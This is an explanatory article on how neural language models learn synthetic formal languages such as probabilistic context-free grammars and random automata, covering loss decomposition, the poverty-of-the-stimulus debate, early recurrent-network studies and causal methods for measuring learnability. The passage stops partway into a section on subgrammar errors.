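# How Neural Networks Learn Formal Languages, and What This Shows About Learning Natural Language

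## Grammars, language models and training curves

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Engineers train it on ordinary writing, from which it learns a good deal of syntax, such as how to make verbs agree with their subjects and how to complete clauses. It is harder to find out what the model learned and when, because nobody has written down the full grammar of English, and nobody can change one rule of English and retrain the model to see the effect. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have avoided these problems by using invented languages. They write a small grammar, generate sentences from it by computer, train a network on those sentences, and compare the network's predictions with the probabilities given by the grammar. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) notes that training on a small grammar is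 also efficient, and that researchers can look for the effect of a single rule or of the grammar's size.

### Languages as sets of strings

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) defines an alphabet as a finite, non-empty set of symbols and a string as a finite sequence of those symbols. A formal language is a set of strings. The linguist Noam Chomsky had to idealize English to treat it this way. *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity* lists his idealizations: the sentences form an infinite set, membership in the set does not depend on meaning, and every string either belongs to the set or does not.

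Even very plain formal languages correspond to bits of English. *One model for the learning of language* gives one in which every *a* brings a *b* with it, much as each number word in "two boats, three accordions" brings a noun:

```
Language:  (ab)+
Strings:   ab, abab, ababab, ...
```

A finite automaton can produce this language. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them along labelled arrows, emitting a symbol at each move:

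```
state 1 --a--> state 2
state 2 --b--> state 1, or stop
```

The current state is all the memory the machine has. That is too little for the language aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), where the machine would have to remember how many *a*s it had emitted; for any fixed number of states, some n is too large. A context-free grammar manages it easily. Each of its rules rewrites one hidden symbol, which never appears in a finished sentence, into a string of symbols. Generation starts from the hidden symbol S and stops when no hidden symbols remain:

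```
S → a S b
S → a b
```

The bracket language, or Dyck language, contains every string in which each opening bracket has its matching closing one. Mitropolsky (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Grammars*, generates it with three rules:

```
Rules:    S → S S,   S → ( S ),   S → nothing
Strings:  (),  (()),  ()(()), ...
```

The bracket language is useful in experiments because nesting is its only structure. With several kinds of bracket, knowing which one to close requires a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. Matching each subject to its verb in the English sentence *the cat the dog the boy owns chases runs* requires a similar kind of memory.

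Chomsky sorted languages into four nested levels according to the machine that can recognize them, and *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* matches each level to its machine. Every level in this Chomsky hierarchy contains the ones above it in the table:

| Level | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | (ab)+ |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton: a finite automaton with a stack | aⁿbⁿ |
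| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton: memory in proportion to the input | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Enumerable | Turing machine: unlimited memory | all computer programs that eventually halt |

Schulz and colleagues work at the context-free level, which in their view covers the vast majority of natural-language syntax, though not all of it.

### One sentence and its probability

A context-free grammar only separates members from non-members. As Mitropolsky notes, that leaves a language model without a distribution to match. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) supplies one. Every rule carries a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules that rewrite the same hidden symbol add up to 1. In this five-rule example NP stands for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase:

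```
S  → NP VP           1.0
NP → dogs            0.8
NP → dogs that VP    0.2
VP → sleep           0.7
VP → chase NP        0.3
```

Starting from S and always rewriting the leftmost hidden symbol gives *NP VP*, then *dogs that VP VP*, then *dogs that sleep VP*, then *dogs that sleep chase NP*, and finally *dogs that sleep chase dogs*. The steps form a tree:

```
S
├── NP
│   ├── dogs
│   ├── that
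│   └── VP
│       └── sleep
└── VP
    ├── chase
    └── NP
        └── dogs
```

This derivation uses each rule once, so the sentence has probability 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0336, about one sentence in thirty. (A finite automaton could generate the same strings, because the recursion in this grammar always sits at the right-hand end of a rule. It would not supply the tree.)

The network receives only the tokens of a sentence, not its tree. The tokens here are whole words, given from left to right and followed by a symbol that marks the end of the sentence. Cotterell and colleagues define a language model as a collection of probability distributions over the next token, one for each possible beginning of a string. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. When a sentence starts with *dogs*, the grammar above gives the next word a probability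 of 0.2 of being *that*, 0.56 of being *sleep* and 0.24 of being *chase*. For the example sentence, the successive probabilities are 1 for *dogs*, 0.2 for *that*, 0.7 for *sleep*, 0.3 for *chase*, 1 for *dogs* and 0.8 for the end symbol, and their product is again 0.0336. A network that got every next-token probability right would give each string the same probability as the grammar does, whether or not anything inside the network resembled a tree.

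Even with an end symbol, a model can assign probability to sequences that never end. Cotterell and colleagues describe a coin that, if its first toss is heads, comes up heads on every later toss. The probabilities at each toss are proper, yet half of the total probability falls on sequences that never end. A badly weighted PCFG can have the same problem. Mitropolsky avoids it by giving the three bracket rules probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so that each S produces an average of 0.9 new ones and the derivation eventually ends.

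### Loss, entropy and checkpoints

Three kinds of network appear often in this research. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each token to the next. A convolutional network applies the same filter to every short window of neighbouring tokens, and stacks layers so that later layers cover longer stretches. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, computes each prediction from all earlier positions at once, using learned weights to determine how much each one counts.

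Training means adjusting the network's parameters to lower a number called the loss. Write P(s) for the probability the grammar gives a string s, and Q(s) for the network's probability. The loss is the cross-entropy, the network's average surprise at strings drawn from the grammar:

$$L = -\sum_s P(s)\log Q(s)$$

The entropy of the grammar is the same quantity with P in both places, $H(P) = -\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)$. It measures how unpredictable the language is even to someone who knows every rule. Adding and subtracting log P(s) inside the sum splits the loss in two:

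$$L = -\sum_s P(s)\log P(s) + \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's distribution equals the grammar's. The loss on a single prediction splits the same way. When a sentence begins with *dogs*, the entropy of the next word is 0.989 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A network that gave equal probability to *that*, *sleep* and *chase* would have a loss of 1.099 nats. The difference of 0.110 nats is the KL divergence, the part of the loss that the network could still remove by learning.

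This identity explains much of the appeal of synthetic languages. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so when the loss on English text stops falling, the network may have learned all there is to learn or may be stuck. With a known grammar, the experimenter can compute the entropy and subtract it from the loss to find exactly how much the network has left to learn.

The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of sentences, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. Each update is a training step. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved at a given step, which lets researchers run the same test on the network as it was at step 100 and at step 10,000. A training curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Some researchers draw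 a different curve, with the size of the training set on the horizontal axis. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) do this in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* because they want to know how much data a network needs. A flat stretch in one kind of curve need not appear in the other.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Researchers have also long disputed how much data children need to learn a language. Chomsky called his side the "argument from poverty of the stimulus". Pullum and Scholz (2002) complain that he left the phrase undefined and that others quickly repeated it. The core of the argument, as Lasnik and Lidz (2016) state it in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, is that experience falls far short of determining what people come to know, so biology must supply much of the rest.

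The usual example is the yes-no question. A child who hears *the man is here* and *is the man here?* could conclude that English forms a question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules fit these sentences, and they give different results only when a relative clause puts another auxiliary before the main one. Children hear few such sentences. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that they make up under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children, and reports a new count of 0.22%. Yet children consistently apply the main-clause rule from about age four and a half.

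Yang and colleagues set out the argument in steps. The learner has to find the right rule among many candidates, from input that is finite, noisy, sometimes misleading, and consistent with most of them. Children find the right rule anyway. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this, so children must bring biases specific to language. Opponents dispute the step about general-purpose learning. They take a distributional view, which holds that statistics about which words occur together carry much more information than the rare decisive sentences do, and that a good enough general learner can extract it.

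Neural networks matter to this dispute because nobody builds a grammar into them. Yang and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on text roughly similar in kind and amount to the language children encounter. The networks performed above chance on four classic test cases after only 10 million words, which counts against the claim that innate syntax is the only possible way to learn grammar. However, children gained more from additional input than the networks did, so this result does not make the networks good models of children.

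Nativists have a reply that does not depend on how well networks predict words. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues (2011) argue that children learn which meanings a string can have as well as which strings are well formed. *Can eagles that fly eat?* can only mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though the second question is also sensible. A network trained on bare strings could predict every word correctly and still provide no evidence about this kind of knowledge. Such a network is not a blank slate either. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) mentions the view that a network's random starting values may happen to encode helpful biases, more often in larger networks.

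So grammar experiments can address only the part of the dispute that concerns form, but they give the experimenter control over the training data that natural text does not. The experimenter can leave out every decisive sentence, or make exactly one sentence in a thousand decisive, and train the model again.

### The first experiments

The method began with the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman of the University of California, San Diego, proposed in 1988. After each input, the network copies the activity of its hidden units (the internal layer between input and output) to a set of context units, which feed into the hidden units at the next step. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained such a network, with only three hidden units, to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings generated by a small finite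 automaton. The psychologist Arthur Reber had used the same automaton in 1967 to study how people learn artificial grammars. Each of its five letters occurs in two places with different successors, so the current letter alone is never enough to predict the next one. When tested on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, the trained network accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected the rest. It also made no errors on strings of more than 100 letters, though the longest in training had 30. Its hidden activity fell into clusters that matched the states of the automaton, but Cleeremans and colleagues found this match only when hidden units were scarce, and larger networks could behave just as well without it.

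In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an early study of learning order, the same three researchers used a reduced automaton and examined the network's hidden units before training, after 100 passes through the data and after 700. At 100 passes the network had learned which letters can follow which but ignored everything earlier, so its predictions after the first *S* in the grammar and after the second were nearly identical. By 700 passes it told the two apart. It began to use the longer path that had led to a letter only in a last phase. The researchers attributed this order to the context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' activity. While that activity is still changing from pass to pass, the network has nothing stable to learn from them.

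Dependencies between distant letters were harder to learn. Cleeremans and colleagues built an automaton in which the last letter depends on the first. When the letters in between had the same statistics for both first letters, the network had still not learned the dependency after 2.4 million letters. When the training strings were changed so that the probabilities of the middle letters depended slightly on the first letter, the network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of test strings and wrongly in 11.3%, and was undecided in the rest, even though the test strings lacked this bias. Accuracy still fell to chance once seven letters separated the first and last. The hidden units retained the first letter only if it helped predict the letters in between.

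In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman moved from letters to English-like sentences, training a network on 10,000 of them, each two or three words long, with a vocabulary of 29. He gave each word an arbitrary code that carried no information about its class. When he averaged the network's hidden activity for each word, the averages still clustered into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. In a footnote, he reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such clusters even in an untrained network, because hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding word, and words of one class follow similar words.

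*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) added embedded clauses a year later. Its grammar had 23 vocabulary items, agreement between subject and verb, verbs with and without objects, and relative clauses that could contain further relative clauses. Elman chose prediction as the task partly because of the dispute over how children learn grammar when they are rarely corrected, since a failed prediction can serve as a correction. The network failed when it was trained on the full grammar from the start, but succeeded when the share of complex sentences rose in four phases from none to 75%. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) took up this effect as "starting small". After *boys who Mary chases*, the trained network predicted a main-clause verb and no object, although *chases* always takes an object directly after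 it in simple sentences. Its internal record of how deeply a clause was embedded degraded after about three levels. The degradation was worst for sentences with a clause in the middle, because a verb has to agree with a noun on the other side of the clause. It was milder when the clauses came at the end, as in *boy chases boy who chases boy*.

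## How a grammar experiment is designed and measured

Grammar experiments still follow the basic method described above, but researchers now often train several networks from different random starting values and test each one at several checkpoints during training. Choices at every step, from the grammar to how predictions are scored, limit what the results can show.

### Choosing a grammar

Schulz and colleagues wrote a small set of PCFGs by hand to cover particular features, such as deep nesting and parts that several rules share. Such grammars make it easy to see what a network has got right, but a finding may depend on quirks of the rules. Researchers can average out these quirks by drawing the rules at random many times and combining the results. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) instead derives a very large PCFG from a treebank, a collection of real sentences with their syntax trees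 marked. The text this grammar generates is closer to natural language in complexity, and its true probabilities are still known.

In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) use random grammars to generate sentences of four tokens. A root symbol produces two hidden symbols, and each of these produces two tokens. Any symbol can produce any ordered pair of symbols, with probabilities that are drawn at random once for each grammar. A single parameter, β, controls how uneven these probabilities are. At β = 1.2, many pairs have an appreciable chance of appearing, while at β = 6, a handful have nearly all the probability.

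Experimenters also choose how ambiguous a grammar is and how many rules it has. Cagnetta and Wyart use the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), a family of random grammars in which no two hidden symbols can produce the same string, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the tree from the bottom up without weighing alternatives. With 32 symbols and rules that produce pairs, there are 1,024 possible pairs, so each of the 32 hidden symbols can have at most 32 rules of its own. If each had all 32, every sequence would be grammatical and equally likely, and a network would have nothing to learn. Cagnetta and Wyart gave each symbol 8 or 11. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets the tree vary from sentence to sentence and uses the number of rules to control how ambiguous whole sentences are.

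A recursive grammar has no longest sentence, so researchers can test a network on deeper nesting than it was trained on. The RHM has no recursion. Its sentences all have the same length, and the token in a given position always has the same place in the tree. Its rules are also equally likely, so all its sentences are too. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text has none of these properties, and that these properties make correlations between tokens in their data fall in sharp steps as the distance between tokens grows. The stages found with such grammars may therefore be sharp partly because of this design.

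Some sentences may be too long for a transformer, which accepts only a limited number of tokens. When Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) trained networks on strings from random automata in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, they therefore discarded the half of the automata with the longest expected strings. Cutting long strings short would have changed their entropy, so the automaton's exact entropy would no longer have been the right baseline.

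### Training runs and checkpoints

Two runs on the same grammar can differ because the starting parameters and the sampled sentences are random. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta ran each of their main settings eight times, each time with a new grammar, starting parameters and sentences, so the spread of their results includes differences between grammars as well as differences between networks. To test whether a second layer helps, they gave one-layer and two-layer transformers identical grammars, so that the choice of grammar could not explain any difference in results.

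They measured the loss on up to 4,096 newly generated sentences, at logarithmically spaced steps early in training and at regular intervals later. They dated a stage of learning by the step at which the loss had moved halfway from one known level to another. The choice of cut-off affects the result. For one stage in the β = 1.2 grammars, training time grew as the vocabulary size to the power 1.05 with the halfway cut-off, but to the power 1.45 when they waited until 10% of the distance remained.

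### Comparing predictions with the true distribution

Many earlier studies scored networks on whether their most probable next symbol was correct, or on whether they gave enough probability to every permitted symbol. Borenstein and colleagues object that such scores treat a language model as a classifier rather than a probability distribution. For example, in the previous section's grammar about dogs, the most probable word after *dogs* is *sleep*, at 0.56. A network that gave *sleep* 0.98 and the other two possible words 0.01 each would rank *sleep* first, so it would have the same accuracy as a perfect model. But its KL divergence would be 1.05 nats, more than nine times that of a network that gave all three words equal probability.

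Borenstein and colleagues instead measure the KL divergence over whole strings, estimating the cross-entropy from a sample. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also compute entropy floors, each of which is the lowest loss any predictor can reach using only a given part of the context, such as the previous token. They calculate the floors from the grammar's rules by summing over all possible hidden symbols, so the floors have no sampling error. A plateau in the loss at one of these floors suggests, but does not prove, which part of the context the network is using.

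### A three-token example

Consider a language with eight symbols and four equally likely sentences:

```
g a c
h a d
g b e
h b f
```

The opening token is *g* or *h*, and the middle token is *a* or *b*. The middle token determines whether the last token comes from {c, d} or {e, f}, and the opening token determines which of the two it is. A network that gives equal probability to all eight symbols has a loss of ln 8 = 2.08 on the last token. Once it has learned that only *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* can come last, the loss is ln 4 = 1.39. If it also uses one of the earlier tokens, it can narrow the choice to two symbols, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. If it uses both, the loss can reach 0.

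Suppose the loss stops falling at 0.69. The network may be using only the middle token or only the opening one, since each carries the same amount of information. It could even be using both weakly, giving probability 1/2 to the right symbol and 1/6 to each of the other three. The loss cannot separate these cases, but swapping one token of the input can:

| Input | Middle token only | Opening token only | Both, weakly |
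|---|---|---|---|
| g a | c or d | c or e | mostly c |
| h a (opening token swapped) | c or d | d or f | mostly d |
| g b (middle token swapped) | e or f | c or e | mostly e |

If the prediction stays the same when *g* becomes *h*, the network is not using the opening token.

Averaging the loss over runs can hide what individual networks do. If half the runs have a loss of 1.39 and the other half 0.69, the average is 1.04, but no network has that loss. Averaging over positions also shrinks the effect. The first two tokens of this language are unpredictable, so each always has a loss of at least 0.69. A final drop from 0.69 to 0 on the last token therefore appears as a drop from 0.69 to 0.46 in the average over all three. This is one reason to measure the loss on a single token.

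Researchers can also swap hidden symbols. Cagnetta and Wyart took a sentence with its tree and either replaced one hidden symbol with another, or kept the symbol and resampled the rule used to expand it. Both changes alter the same stretch of tokens below that symbol. If a layer of the network records only which hidden symbol is present, its activity should change when the symbol changes and stay the same when only the rule changes.

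### Two clocks

Learning can be measured against the number of training steps or the size of the training set, and the two are easy to confuse. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta counted steps, with newly generated sentences at every step. Cagnetta and Wyart varied the size of the training set and, for each size, trained until the loss on that set fell to 0.001. For their convolutional networks, they then kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 32,768 separate sentences. Each point on their curve is therefore the result of a complete run, and the curve does not show what happened during the run.

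In the three-token language, either the number of training steps or the training data alone can limit learning. A batch of 128 fresh sentences will almost certainly contain all four kinds, so the data include everything needed for perfect prediction from the first step. A plateau at 0.69 could then only mean that gradient descent was slow to use that information. But if the training set is fixed and contains only *g a c* and *h b f*, either context token is enough to predict the last one, and a network can reach a training loss of zero while ignoring the other context token. The network would need a third sentence to correct this, however many more steps it trained on these two.

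In richer languages the two causes are harder to separate, because with fresh data the number of sentences grows with the number of steps. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta calculated how much the training method alone can matter. They analysed a linear model that predicts the second of two tokens from the first, with a grammar in which many pairs are likely. For the same grammar and number of sentences per step, the number of steps should grow as the square of the vocabulary size under plain gradient descent, but only in proportion to it under Adam, a common version that scales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.

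*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that models can learn faster when they repeat a smaller dataset than when they train only on fresh samples. In one experiment, small transformers had to infer a linear rule from 15 examples in the input. Training had four phases, which used 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the data that a run on fresh samples would have used. The number of distinct examples is therefore not a reliable measure of how many training steps a model needs.

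Models sometimes learn a grammar's rules in the same order whether progress is measured by dataset size or by training time. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, used both measures with the RHM. A diffusion model learns to restore a string in which random symbols have replaced some of the tokens, and can then generate new strings starting from pure noise. The researchers had each trained model generate 1,024 strings and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level of the tree. As the fixed dataset grew, models mastered the rules for neighbouring tokens first, then those at higher levels. Models trained on fresh data mastered the levels in the same order as training went on. This is good evidence that the two measures give the same order for this kind of model and grammar, though that could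 not be assumed beforehand.

The difference matters when two studies seem to conflict. Schulz and colleagues found that networks learn the parts of a grammar in parallel, whereas Cagnetta and Wyart found that they learn in stages. Schulz and colleagues attribute the different results to the RHM's lack of recursion and to the fact that Cagnetta and Wyart's networks predict only the last token. The studies also track learning differently, since Schulz and colleagues follow the loss during training. But this cannot fully explain the conflict, because Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also found stages over training steps in some of their grammars.

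### Separating frequency from difficulty

To learn which structures are hard for a network and how many examples of each it needs, researchers usually train networks on many random languages and look for correlations. Borenstein and colleagues generated 2,100 probabilistic automata, sampled 20,000 strings from each, and trained 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers of various sizes. They used regression to relate the KL divergence to properties of the automata. Divergence rose with the expected length of the strings and with the automaton's rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the next-symbol probabilities in all its states. For an automaton with average properties, divergence was about 55% higher for transformers than for recurrent networks.

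Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, cite that study, which shares three authors with their own, as an example of a standard method that ignores confounders. They illustrate the problem with an automaton whose strings come in two kinds:

```
Starting with a:  only a's               a, aa, aaa, ...
Starting with b:  an odd number of b's   b, ba, bbb, babab, ...
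```

The strings that start with *b* are a version of PARITY, a language known to be hard for transformers. A string may end only when the number of *b*s so far is odd, so each new *b* changes whether the string may end. The probability of the opening letter determines how many PARITY strings a corpus contains. It also changes the average string length, because the two kinds of string differ in length. If a network trained on few PARITY strings does badly on them, it may have had too few examples, the change in length may have hurt it, or PARITY may be hard for that kind of network.

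Selection causes a further problem when researchers compare many automata. Suppose they group corpora by how often some letter occurs. Corpora with few occurrences will come mostly from automata that rarely produce the letter, and those automata may be easier to learn for other reasons. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let D be the training corpus, M the performance of the trained network, and 𝒫 the set of corpora in which the letter occurs exactly N times:

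$$\mu_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}] \qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \mathrm{do}(D \in \mathcal{P})]$$

The quantity on the left averages over corpora that happened to have N occurrences, so its selection of automata is biased. For the quantity on the right, the experimenter makes every automaton produce a corpus with N occurrences, which keeps the original mix of automata.

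### Sampling an exact number of occurrences

To get a corpus with the required count N, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculate the counts in advance, using a piece of algebra they call the binning semiring. Generating corpora until one has the right count would be simpler, but it soon becomes impractical because the chance of success falls exponentially as N moves away from the count the automaton would normally produce.

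In an ordinary calculation with an automaton, each transition has one number, its probability. The binning semiring replaces that number with a list. Position 0 holds the probability of no target occurrences, position 1 holds the probability of exactly one, and so on, with the last position covering all higher counts. If a step produces the target letter with probability 0.3, its list is (0.7, 0.3). The method combines two consecutive steps by multiplying probabilities and adding counts, as in multiplying polynomials. Two steps with the list (0.7, 0.3) give (0.49, 0.42, 0.09), the probabilities of zero, one and two occurrences. The method combines alternative paths by adding their lists entry by entry.

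Applying this to the whole automaton gives the probability of each possible count in a string, and combining these probabilities across all the strings gives the probability of each count in a corpus. The sampler first divides the N occurrences among the strings, choosing each division with the correct probability. It then generates each string one symbol at a time, weighting every possible move by the probability that the rest of the string will contain exactly the number of occurrences still required. The resulting corpora have the same distribution as those from the generate-and-discard method, but the researchers found the sampler about a hundred times faster.

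The sampler removes the biased selection of automata, but it does not hold everything else in the corpus constant. If 500 strings must contain many more *b*s than usual, they will probably also be longer than usual. The causal curves therefore show the effect of making an automaton generate more occurrences of the target, including the effects of any other changes that accompany them. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tried a second intervention, which fixes how many strings contain the target at least once.

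### Measuring one state at a time

A network can have a low overall KL divergence and still be wrong about a rare structure. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore divide the divergence among the states of the automaton, much as Schulz and colleagues divide it among subgrammars:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_{q} n(q)\,D(q)$$

Here n(q) is the expected number of visits to state q in a string, and D(q) is the average divergence between the automaton's next-symbol probabilities and the network's after string beginnings that lead to q. Reporting D(q) without multiplying it by n(q) keeps a state's frequency from directly affecting its score. The same method works for a single symbol or transition.

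They also changed the training by giving their networks the automaton's full next-symbol distribution at each position, whereas an ordinary language model receives only the symbol that came next. Each string therefore gave their networks more information, so the number of occurrences they needed can't be used to estimate the number needed in ordinary training. The networks were transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain), with about 128,000 parameters each.

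### What changed under intervention

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drew 200 sets of transition probabilities for the PARITY automaton, using all of them in the correlational analysis and 80 in the interventions as well. They sampled corpora of 500 strings, trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on each corpus, and reported the best run of each type so that unlucky runs would not distort the comparison. As the number of PARITY occurrences grew, the transformer's divergence in the state reached after an odd number of *b*s levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Transformers were already expected to struggle here on theoretical grounds, so this result mainly shows that the method can recover a known difference. The causal and correlational curves differed even for this small automaton.

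With larger automata, part of the correlational trend was misleading. The researchers generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and intervened on 97 of them, using ten sets of probabilities for each. Under intervention, the divergence for a symbol fell as the symbol occurred more often. In the correlational data, it rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. The rise would suggest that more examples make a symbol harder to learn. The researchers attribute it to selection, because few automata naturally produce a corpus with so few occurrences of a symbol, and those that do are easier to learn.

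To test whether the gap between correlational and interventional results depends on comparing automata with different structures, they drew a single automaton with 40 states, kept its transitions fixed, and varied only the probabilities. They used 400 sets of probabilities for the correlational curves and ten for the interventions. The gap remained in most of the eight states they plotted. At three states, the two methods differed by around a factor of ten or more when occurrences were few. At a fourth, the curves ran nearly parallel, and at a fifth, they met once occurrences became frequent. Because the gap varies so much within one automaton, no single correction could fix correlational results.

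These results are evidence against reading a correlational curve as the effect of adding examples, but they do not overturn every finding of Borenstein and colleagues. Their regression adjusts for the properties it includes, and they varied rank deliberately, building as many as eight automata with the same transitions but different ranks. This supports their result on rank better than a simple correlation would, although changing the rank also changes the probabilities, and with them the entropy and the expected length. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each type of network at only one size, did not tune the training settings, and do not present their results as a thorough comparison of LSTMs and transformers. Their sampler also requires a target that it can count exactly. In natural text, someone would first have to label each occurrence of a structure, and the labels would be approximate.

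## Theory: how the training loss divides over the parts of a grammar

A context-free grammar has no finite list of states at which to measure the error, because its stack can grow without limit. Schulz and colleagues instead divide the loss among the parts of the grammar that are themselves grammars, which they call subgrammars. Earlier research on polynomials and XOR functions similarly studied how a network's learning of a function depends on the simpler functions that make it up.

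### Inner and outer subgrammars

An inner subgrammar covers everything that one hidden symbol can produce. To build it, start from that symbol, keep all its rules, then keep all the rules of every hidden symbol they mention, and continue until nothing new turns up. The probabilities stay the same. Mitropolsky gives the example of a toy programming language, where a vertical bar separates alternative rules:

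```
S    → if COND then DO else DO
COND → x | y | ( COND and COND ) | ( COND or COND )
DO   → return | S
```

Starting from COND gives a small language of conditions, such as *( x and y )*, which are pieces of programs and never whole ones. Starting from DO brings back all the rules, because DO can produce S. Schulz and colleagues call an inner subgrammar proper if it cannot produce S, so the subgrammar that starts from COND is proper and the one that starts from DO is not.

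They prove that every grammar breaks down into inner subgrammars in exactly one way. In a diagram of this breakdown, hidden symbols that can produce each other share a node. In the toy language, S and DO share the top node, and COND has its own node below. Each node has an arrow back to itself, because a program can contain another program and a condition can contain another condition.

An outer subgrammar starts from S but drops some of the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1 again. Dropping the rule NP → *dogs that* VP from the earlier grammar about dogs leaves a language of two sentences, *dogs sleep* and *dogs chase dogs*. Every string of an outer subgrammar is a complete sentence of the full language, so outer subgrammars come closer to a simplified language for beginners.

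### Splitting the divergence

Suppose a grammar's only rule for S is S → A B, neither A nor B can produce S, and the last token of A's string always shows that A has finished, as a closing bracket might. A produces the string *a*, and B produces the string *b*, which we take to include the end-of-sentence marker. The grammar chooses *a* and *b* independently, so P(ab) = P_A(a) P_B(b).

The model has no such parts. But it predicts from left to right, so the chain rule of probability gives Q(ab) = Q(a) Q(b | a), where Q(a) is the product of its next-token probabilities over *a*, and Q(b | a) is the product over *b* once *a* has appeared. The log ratio for a single sentence is therefore

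$$\log\frac{P(ab)}{Q(ab)} = \log\frac{P_A(a)}{Q(a)} + \log\frac{P_B(b)}{Q(b\mid a)}$$

Averaging over all the sentences of the grammar gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P_A(a)\log\frac{P_A(a)}{Q(a)} + \sum_a P_A(a)\sum_b P_B(b)\log\frac{P_B(b)}{Q(b\mid a)}$$

The first sum is the model's error on A. The second is its error on B, averaged over everything that can come before B. Mitropolsky calls each of these a sub-divergence. The contexts in the average come from the grammar, not the model, so errors in predicting A are not counted again under B.

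For example, suppose A produces *x* or *y* and B produces *u* or *v*, all with even odds. A model gives *x* a probability of 0.8. After *x* it correctly gives *u* and *v* even odds, but after *y* it gives *u* a probability of 0.9. Its error on A is 0.22 nats. Its error on B is 0 after *x* and 0.51 after *y*, which averages to 0.26. The total is 0.48 nats, and comparing the probabilities of the four whole sentences gives the same figure.

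If A always becomes C D, the same step splits A's term into one for C and one for D. The contexts for D then include C's string as well as anything that came before A. We can repeat this until the remaining subgrammars produce only tokens, or only tokens and copies of themselves. The argument holds for any left-to-right model, not just neural networks, and at any point in training, including when a network's parameters are still random.

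When S has several rules, the sum needs one more term, for predicting which rule the grammar will use. Suppose S becomes A half the time and B the other half, and a model matches the grammar exactly. The model gives each string of A half the probability that A alone would give it, so the log ratio for that string is ln 2. The same is true for B, so the terms average 0.69 nats, although the true divergence is zero. The published proof misses the extra term because it leaves the probability of the chosen rule out of the logarithm. The proof can be repaired by comparing the model with A on only the strings of A, with the model's probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and counting the choice between A and B separately.

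Schulz and colleagues include such a term in their theorem on outer subgrammars. It divides the sentences of the full language into those that the smaller grammar can produce ("in") and the rest ("out"):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = P(\text{in})\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{in}} + P(\text{out})\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{choice}}$$

The last term compares how often the grammar and the model produce each kind of sentence. The formula is exact only if the "in" term weights sentences as the full grammar does, and rescaling the rules changes those weights. For example, *dogs sleep* makes up 74% of the sentences without *that* in the full dogs grammar, but 70% in the outer subgrammar.

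### When the parts have errors of their own

In the example above, the model has one distribution for B after *x* and another after *y*, so its error on B is not a single KL divergence between two distributions. The sub-divergence is an average of the two errors.

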